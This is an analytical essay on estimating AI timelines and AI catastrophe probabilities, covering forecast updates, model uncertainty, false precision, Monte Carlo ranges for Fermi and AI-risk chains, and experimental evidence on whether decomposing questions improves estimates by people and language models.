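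In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo changed his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. One reason they gave was that they had switched to a new version of a measure by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Because they named this input, readers who distrust the new measure know which part of the change to question.

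On 16 August the AI Futures Project published another update, subtitled "Uplift and Revenue", in which it promised more methods for forecasting when coding would be automated. Additional methods are valuable if they use different evidence. AI companies' revenue does not depend on METR's choice of test tasks, so a revenue-based forecast can expose an error that a task-based forecast would miss. The two forecasts will still share some errors, since excitement about AI may raise both revenue and forecasters' expectations.

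The group's experience also shows how easily the public can misread a distribution of dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but nearly everyone on the team still considered the scenario's date close to the most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median. If the chances for 2027, 2028 and 2029 are 20%, 18% and 14%, and no later year has more than 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls in 2029. Longterm Wiki summarises a correction in which the group complained that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* had exaggerated how much it had changed its mind by comparing its old most likely years with its new medians.

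A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make the model less uncertain. The project replied that uncertainty should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily grow in a particular case. If progress looks slower than expected, the possible dates spread over many more years, partly because the model assumes that computing power and the workforce will grow more slowly in later years.

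### Does such a model only restate opinions?

Critics complain that this kind of model turns its makers' hunches into a curve. The makers have to judge whether an unsolved problem will take years or decades, and equally well-informed people could judge differently. If the forecast fails, critics say, the error will probably be in those hunches rather than in the arithmetic.

The group itself has provided some evidence for this complaint. The same equations can evidently represent either Lifland's or Kokotajlo's opinions, since the group changed the model's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion about what its members believed.

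In 2025, the blogger titotal published a long, more technical critique of the group's earlier timeline models, much of it about the shape of their curves. An invented example shows why shape matters. Suppose that AI can now do tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length doubles every six months. AI will reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in five and a half years. If it can only do one-minute tasks today, getting there takes three years longer. Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from one hour, AI reaches 2,000 hours in about three years and five months, and starting from one minute takes only nine months more. However short today's tasks are, all future doublings together take no more than five years. Evidence about what AI can do today then hardly affects the forecast, which depends mostly on the assumption that progress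 accelerates.

Defenders reply that forecasts of rapid progress are more than hunches because they extend measured trends. They add that sceptics also make an assumption, namely that progress will slow down, and that AI has repeatedly done things years before people expected. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats long timelines as the neutral position. But more than one curve can fit the same trend, and the fact that other people have been too pessimistic does not show that this particular model is right.

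Even a model that only restates opinions can correct an estimate if its structure is sound, because people have a poor grasp of what their own opinions imply. Until they do the calculation, a doctor who knows all the figures about breast cancer screening may still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. But such a model cannot supply missing evidence about its inputs, so adding equations does not make a guess about a problem's difficulty more reliable.

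### Telling an explanation from an excuse

A determined person can explain away any model. They can raise one probability, find another route to the outcome and attribute any remaining gap to unknown factors. Requiring them to explain their disagreement with the model constrains them only if they accept some limits before they see the result.

Alexander's remarks about politics suggest one such limit. He notes that people approve of a war under one party's president and are horrified by the same war under the other's. This would be harder if they had to put a number on the suffering caused by war before knowing which war they were judging. A forecaster can likewise decide in advance which steps to include, what evidence would change each one, and how large a gap needs an explanation. Kaufman did something similar with his threshold for signing up for cryonics.

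A written record of adjustments can reveal habits that a single adjustment would not. If a forecaster has compared twenty direct estimates with twenty models and kept the direct estimate every time, the models are having no effect, even if each explanation sounds reasonable. If the forecaster has instead raised all twenty models' results, they should ask whether the models share a fault or whether the forecaster simply likes dramatic answers. These patterns can be visible long before anyone knows whether the events will happen.

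It also matters whether a model can surprise the people who made it. If they keep changing the inputs until the output looks right, its agreement with their intuition is not evidence for that intuition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders passed this test, since their ten-step chain changed their minds. But a model can also surprise its makers because it is wrong, as critics argued theirs was. The AI Futures Project's medians have moved in both directions, as one would expect if its forecasters were responding to evidence, but the same could happen if they were following fashion.

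People who have put a number on record may want to stay close to it. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, although under his own rule he should have thought a change that large less than 50% likely. He considered whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change. He concluded that he might just have been wrong before, and that in such cases it is "best to just say oops" and move to the better number.

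## The case against precise numbers

Some critics doubt that a precise probability is worth having, even after a forecaster has reconciled a model with an intuition. The strictest think nobody should put a probability on an unprecedented event. Others would accept a range, and the most moderate would accept a single number as long as nobody makes a decision based on it alone.

Some people have long refused to give any number. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities. They also give the usual reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it has precedents depends on what counts as similar. For example, no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but many had withdrawn from international agreements.

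Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this reply. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say their objection is empirical and that better evidence could in theory remove it. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine. If it bans the open release of AI models, for instance, everyone who would have benefited loses out, and telling them "a good forecaster said 10%" does little to justify the ban.

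### Why asteroids are easier

Scientists have good evidence for estimating the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though such an impact would be unprecedented. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

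Forecasters of AI catastrophe have looked for similar evidence in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Estimates of the computing power such an AI would need, like the one in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's third step, start from tenuous assumptions about the brain and do not address control.

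That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

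Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters' track records are a poor guide to whom to trust on small risks, because exaggerating those risks barely affects their scores. Two forecasters answer separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under the Brier score, the average squared error, each would have to answer around a trillion.

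Those figures are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule, including about 1,000 on events with a true chance below 1%. No forecaster has a record like that for important rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it. In addition, the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens, so a forecaster with a vague range in mind has a reason to report the upper end. They do not examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That is a political view, and a reader can reject it and still accept their arguments about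 evidence.

### Digits that nobody believes

*False precision* means stating a number more exactly than the evidence or reasoning behind it allows, and multiplying estimates easily produces it. Carlsmith gave each of his six probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, yet their exact product is 5.1376%. If rounding were his only source of error, and each figure he had in mind was within 2.5 points of the one he wrote, the product could be anything from 3.9% to 6.6%, so even the first digit is doubtful. His own low and high inputs gave a much wider range, from 0.1% to 40%.

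A precise figure can also express pure ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a safeguard may give it a 50% chance of failing because that seems neutral. As with Yudkowsky's stages, the answer then depends on how they divide up the problem. The chance that all the safeguards fail is 6% if they count four independent ones and 25% if they count two. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses this kind of indifference in a model of AI risk made of several layers, and argues that the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it might first seem. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. As the terms are usually used, a roulette player faces risk because the odds are known, while someone guessing about four untested safeguards faces uncertainty. Either could give an estimate of 6%, and a reader couldn't tell from the figure alone whether it was based on known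 odds or a guess.

Readers then have to turn the number back into a judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts translate vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears, and they would rather "cut the charade of quantification".

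A forecaster can avoid unnecessary digits by writing "about 5%" and adding a range. The harder problem is that the range, like the estimate itself, usually assumes that the calculation is structured correctly.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

*Model uncertainty* is the chance that this assumption is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why it matters most for very small probabilities. When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, they have really calculated its chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the probability that everyone else needs is

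P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The first product is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

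The second product acts as a floor, so the total would hardly change if the scientists lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is a more extreme case. Before it began work, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have never published a probability for this, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Anyone who adopted that number would have to be almost inconceivably sure that the theory, the model and the arithmetic contained no relevant mistake.

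The possibility of a flaw in the safety argument does not make the collider dangerous. A flaw would not by itself create a black hole, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may also be extremely small. But the physicists need more than a very small calculated probability to justify their confidence.

Serious mistakes are fairly common in published science. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues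 use a short chain to estimate the chance that an argument is sound, multiplying the chances that its background theory is adequate, that the model derived from the theory is adequate, and that the calculation is correct.

If an argument puts a probability at one in a billion, a flaw in it probably means that the true probability is higher, because almost any other value is. With a stated probability of 40%, the true value could as easily be lower. The correction for possible flaws is also trivial for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. For small risks, a second argument can shrink the correction. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. A second argument helps much less if it relies on the same theory as the first.

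For AI, this formula causes the most trouble for very low estimates. Thorstad multiplied six figures and got 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a serious mistake, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does, the total is at least 0.01%, or 500 times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance. If there is a 10% chance that their ten steps have the wrong structure, and a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if they do, the total more than triples to about 1.4%. Carlsmith's 5% is less vulnerable because a flaw in his argument could move it up or down.

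Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more sceptical lesson from the same fact. They say no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so any forecast that allows for this chance is a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values for the missing terms are very unlikely, but think crude ones are enough to change how we read a tiny probability. They are right, although crude values are not enough to determine what probability we should use instead. Changing both missing terms from one in 1,000 to one in 100 raises the floor from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either answer.

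### Carrying ranges through the calculation

A model with the right structure can still give a badly misleading answer if each input is a single best guess. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of alien civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars around which they might have arisen. People often approach his question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how many years a civilisation remains detectable. They usually enter one number for each factor.

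*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates the danger of precise numbers with nine invented factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the best guesses gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty sky would be deeply puzzling.

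They then had a computer draw each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat this many times. The simulated galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

The average number of civilisations is 100 whether the calculation uses best guesses or ranges. With ranges, a few combinations of high values produce thousands of civilisations and pull the average up, while half of all combinations produce about nine or fewer. The calculation with best guesses goes wrong because it treats the factors as known. Each unknown factor has the same value for every star, so if life is very hard to start, it is hard to start everywhere, and having 100 billion stars reduces the chance of an empty galaxy much less than it seems to.

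Sandberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates that scientists had published. To make each forecast, they picked a value for each factor at random from the literature and multiplied the values together. The average forecast was 53 million civilisations in our galaxy and the median was 100, yet 30% of the forecasts were below one. They think even this understates our ignorance. We know the rate of star formation to within a factor of about ten, but they argue that the uncertainty about how often life begins covers at least 200 powers of ten.

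### Ranges for AI risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Bates applied the same method to a version of Carlsmith's chain. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, about each step towards an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. A calculation from their answers that ignored uncertainty gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing an answer to each step at random. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about 5%. His headline figure was their geometric mean, 1.6%.

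The forecasts bunch at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total unchanged. This is a real feature of multiplying a chain of probabilities, and it gave Bates good grounds for one of his recommendations, that funders should pay for research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

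The 1.6% is much harder to defend. If two possible worlds are equally likely, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in one and a 30% risk in the other, the overall chance of catastrophe is the simple average, about 15%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, and an insurer who based premiums on it would expect to lose a lot of money. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, carrying ranges through a chain does not change the simple average, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Ranges greatly changed the result of the Fermi calculation because it estimated the chance that none of 100 billion stars would produce a civilisation, rather than the chance of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

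A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' opinions about one event, and the dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, was roughly about this use. One commenter understood why Bates had used a geometric mean by default but thought he had vastly exaggerated how sure we should be that it was right. Bates replied that he had fairly sound reasons for his choice, but that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too. However, he was inconsistent in treating each artificial forecast as an opinion when he averaged them and as a possible world when he said that we probably live in a low-risk one. If the forecasts are possible worlds, the simple average applies, and Bates put that average at perhaps 15%.

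He also acknowledged that the method fails when the answers to different steps are correlated. Combining one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment may produce a set of views that no real forecaster holds. Another critic pointed out that the 5,000 forecasts all share one structure, so they don't measure the danger from routes that the chain leaves out. Bates agreed that the total risk from AI was substantially higher than 1.6%.

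### What forecasters lose by rounding

If precise numbers were meaningless, making them vaguer would do no harm. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The forecasts were numerical probabilities that 1,832 people gave between 2011 and 2015 for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

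The researchers replaced each number with the midpoint of a broader category and checked how much worse the Brier scores became. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They chose the categories to match the language of intelligence reports.

| Scale | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss of accuracy, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, as when analysts write only "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562% |
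| Three levels, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% | 40% |
| The seven unequal levels that US intelligence officially recommends | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If an event happens, a forecast of 95% has a squared error of 0.0025, and rounding it to 83.3% makes the error eleven times as large. Their median loss on the two-level scale was 142%. Still, their extra digits contained information. Even untrained people working alone lost 15% on average when the researchers rounded their forecasts to two levels. People who had received an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than others. Education and numeracy made little difference.

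These results are strong evidence against phrases like "we judge that", but only weak evidence against a good set of seven probability words, at least for ordinary forecasters. Friedman and colleagues note that people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the data cannot show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead.

For rare events, the most relevant evidence comes from forecasts between 0 and 14%. Rounding all of these to about 7% made the superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, so they could evidently tell a 1% event from a 7% one over a few months. For the whole group, the same rounding made the average score slightly worse but the median slightly better, and it improved both under the logarithmic rule. Many forecasters in the group would have done better to say 7% than 1%. The test could not go much lower, because the researchers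 had to change every 0% to 1% for the logarithmic scores, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. The study therefore does not support claims to know that a risk is 0.4% rather than 2%.

### Deciding without a number

Refusing to give a number does not remove the uncertainty. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that an invasion of Cuba by exiles had about a 30% chance of success. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. The phrase was no more cautious than the number, and it left Kennedy unaware that his advisers expected the invasion to fail.

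Decisions also imply probabilities. A government that declines to spend $1 billion on a measure that might prevent $1 trillion of damage is acting as if the measure had less than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support them either. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough, contested probabilities from experts. It dismisses the worry that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could then justify anything, because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer will not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust those claimed probabilities.

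Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so the policies should do some good in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say these would probably increase the risk, but that claim needs evidence as much as a forecast of 10% does.

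Another reader gave a better reason for not using a probability alone. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and they can't learn that from an overall figure. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a terrible mistake.

A range does not fully replace a single number either. Friedman and colleagues point out that someone who says a probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55% should bet as if it were 50%. The width of the range shows how robust the estimate is, in Karnofsky's sense, which helps people decide whether to wait or investigate. The range matters far more for a quantity, such as a number of civilisations or a date, because different values require different plans.

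### Broad forecasts of dates

Toby Ord, who worked on both the accelerator paper and the Fermi paper, made this case for AI timelines in 2026. He thinks most people who argue about whether transformative AI will come soon or late should instead hold a broad distribution over dates, because well-informed experts disagree widely and none of us can be confident which ones are right. His median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, but his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years away.

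Even forecasters known for predicting early dates have broad distributions. Ord examined Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year was 2028 and its median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a one in ten chance that such AI was more than about 25 years away. The same distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later terms. Someone who heard only "four years" would probably plan for three to five, and would be unprepared for most of these possibilities.

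Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. A minister may pick the most convenient date that experts consider credible, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister may wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen until there is only time for hasty measures. Ord uses his own probability distribution to make choices. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, roughly the time a new book needs to have an effect, so he thinks a book on the subject keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

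One of Ord's readers doubted that friends without a statistical background could use a probability distribution. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is hardly more precise than the phrases that sceptics of numbers prefer, but it includes two dates that people can later check.

Another reader accepted the case for breadth but still thought most people should concentrate on the early dates. He gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years. He argued that work aimed at that possibility has more influence, both because the danger is greater if AI arrives early and because people can plan for a world that still resembles today's.

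## Does breaking a question up make the answer more accurate?

Errors in the steps of a long chain can cancel out, as its defenders expect, or add up, as its opponents expect, depending on how large they are and whether they go in the same direction. Researchers have compared direct and decomposed estimates since the 1970s, mostly on questions whose answers they could look up.

### How errors combine in a product

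Errors in a chain multiply, so it is easiest to measure them on a logarithmic scale, where they add. Suppose a chain has *n* steps, the log error at each step has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors at any two steps have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the product's log error is then

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With four steps and σ = 0.5, each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the whole chain is 1.0, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 1.6, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4.9. This correlation is between the forecaster's errors. The conditional probabilities should already account for any dependence between the events themselves.

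The table shows how large a direct estimate's log error must be, as a multiple of the log error at a single step, for the chain to be more accurate.

| Steps | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

With ten steps, even a modest correlation makes the requirement hard to meet. The formula also leaves out any bias a forecaster brings to every step.

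Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a low estimate can be too low by a larger factor than a high one, and can distort the final answer more. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step chain, the 16% for computing costs could be too low by a factor of six, but the 95% for avoiding a severe depression can be too low by only about 5%. A forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on the low estimates.

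Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error in a decomposed probability judgement from the properties of its parts. They used it to calculate how much this error differs from that of a direct estimate. Random error is the variation in a person's answers when they are asked the same question again, so reducing it makes forecasters more consistent but does not necessarily correct a bias they share.

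Shared errors can be very large. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors came from mistakes shared by all its answers to a question, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. When the models debated, their answers moved much closer together but the shared error stayed the same. Many estimates from one source can therefore contain little more information than a single estimate. The study did not measure how strongly errors correlate across the steps of a chain, because the models answered the same questions repeatedly.

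### Guessing quantities

Armstrong and colleagues tested decomposition on 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania, expecting errors to offset one another. About half the students estimated quantities such as American tobacco production directly. The others estimated the parts, and the researchers combined their answers. The decomposed estimates were significantly more accurate in nine of 13 comparisons and less accurate in one. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

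Decomposition helped most with the hardest question, which asked how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent to a radio contest. The typical direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 831 in one group of students and 351 in another. Decomposition reduced these errors to factors of 148 and 185, but the answers were still too far off to be useful. The correct number was 66.5 million. The published paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion, which is over 300 cards for every person in the United States, and other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.

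Part of the benefit may have come from extra thought. In the first group of students, breaking up the tobacco question cut the typical error from a factor of 103 to 2.1. In the third group, where the researchers told everyone to use the full 15 minutes, it cut the error only from 9.0 to 5.7. The researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions, so time may not explain the difference. Still, anyone comparing the two methods should give both groups the same time and check that they use it.

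Nearly twenty years later, Armstrong helped show that the method is useful in fewer cases than he had thought. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that it helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, because people have little feel for millions or billions and tend to guess a more ordinary number. They first reanalysed an earlier experiment by MacGregor and others. On six questions with large and uncertain answers, such as the amount of mail handled by post offices, the typical direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 99 and the typical decomposed estimate by a factor of 3. On five easier questions, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 2.3.

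They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. These people made 1,078 estimates on ten questions. An error of 2 in the table means the typical answer was twice or half the true value.

| Quantity | Direct error | Decomposed error |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
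| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition was more accurate for five of the last six quantities, which all have at least seven digits, but for only one of the first four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting the decomposed error from the direct one. Dividing the direct error by the decomposed one shows how many times more accurate the estimates became. By that measure, the results for the large quantities ranged from a loss on *TV Guide* to a 50-fold gain on car accidents, and the middle two were gains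 of 1.7 and 6.6 times.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how the method can fail. People's estimates of each part varied as much as their direct estimates of the answer, so the parts were no easier to judge. The middle half of the direct answers spanned a factor of about ten, but when the researchers multiplied the parts together, the middle half of the results spanned a factor of almost 140. The researchers had expected people to know the population of the United States, but the median estimate was wrong by a factor of about two.

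Decomposition mainly prevented enormous mistakes. Across all ten questions, 9.0% of the decomposed estimates were within 10% of the true value, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. People who estimated the parts were slightly less overconfident. They expected 32.6% of their answers to be that close, while those who estimated directly expected 38.9%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar difficulty with large numbers in language models. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards about a million. This fits MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation of why direct estimates of large quantities go wrong. But the models had instructions to reason explicitly, so reasoning in steps does not necessarily remove the problem.

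Other experiments have been less favourable. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions over quantities from almanacs, including a median and a range they thought the answer was very unlikely to fall outside. Some people judged the quantity directly, some judged parts chosen by the researchers, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of the medians or the calibration of the distributions. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so finding the steps easier is a poor guide to whether the answer will improve.

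Decomposition has done better with time series such as sales figures. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1990 computer program that guided people to identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before making a forecast. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured judgements and about as good as those of statistical methods. But these forecasters could see past values, so they had evidence for each part.

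### Estimating probabilities

Experiments on probabilities are closer to the forecasts people make about transformative technology, but there are fewer of them. The most favourable one tested a different kind of decomposition from a chain. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher had graduate business students answer 32 general knowledge questions. For some estimates, the students considered a related event B and judged how likely the answer A was if B was true and if B was false. The rule for combining these judgements is

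P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

The combined answers were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered again later. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme probabilities.

The rule produces a weighted average, and averaging reduces random errors. Suppose the true values are 60% for A given B, 20% for A given not B, and 50% for B. If a person's three judgements are each typically wrong by ten percentage points, and the errors are independent, the combined answer is typically wrong by only about eight. Multiplying a chain of uncertain probabilities doesn't average them, so the students' success is little evidence about whether a ten-step chain would help.

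Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, tested something much closer to a chain. They had 36 people forecast real events, one at a time and in combinations. For the combinations, they compared people's direct estimates with estimates calculated from the same people's probabilities for the parts, including conditional probabilities. The calculated estimates were no better calibrated, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not.

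The forecasters also predicted combinations of events directly about as well as they predicted single events. This is a problem for the theory behind decomposition, which assumes that simpler questions are easier to judge. However, the forecasters had no training, and 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from decomposition, though the result gives no reason to expect a large one.

### Formulas against overall judgement

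The evidence is much stronger for using a formula to combine information already collected. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for this in the 1950s, comparing predictions by experts who weighed the facts about a person in their heads with predictions from fixed rules applied to the same facts. A review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 supported his conclusion that rules generally match or beat overall judgement.

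Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Hillel Einhorn, who found that decomposition was better than overall judgement at predicting how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live. Goldberg's formulas for psychiatric diagnosis also outperformed the clinicians they were modelled on, because the formulas were more consistent.

In such studies, the outcomes of many similar cases show which facts matter, and the facts are mostly observations such as test scores. A forecaster facing an unprecedented event has neither advantage. The studies therefore give this forecaster a good reason to multiply the steps' probabilities with a calculator instead of judging the product by feel, but much less reason to trust the steps themselves.

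### Tests with language models

Language models can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in several ways, which makes large comparisons practical. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 sets of instructions with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that closed in December 2024. One instruction told the models to divide the question into components, another to divide the event, and a third to divide the period before the deadline. None of the three made a significant difference to accuracy.

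More elaborate reasoning sometimes made forecasts less accurate. Telling the models to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information worsened the average Brier score by 0.030. Lower scores are better, and the models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. A second experiment, which also included two models trained to reason at length, tested a method written by superforecasters. It told the models to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each was true, and then settle on a final answer. This worsened the score by 0.023.

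This instruction resembles the method that helped the business students, but it left out how likely the related statements were and what the odds would be if they were false, so the models could not calculate a weighted average. Its failure is evidence against considering conditions without a rule for combining them, not against conditional probabilities in general.

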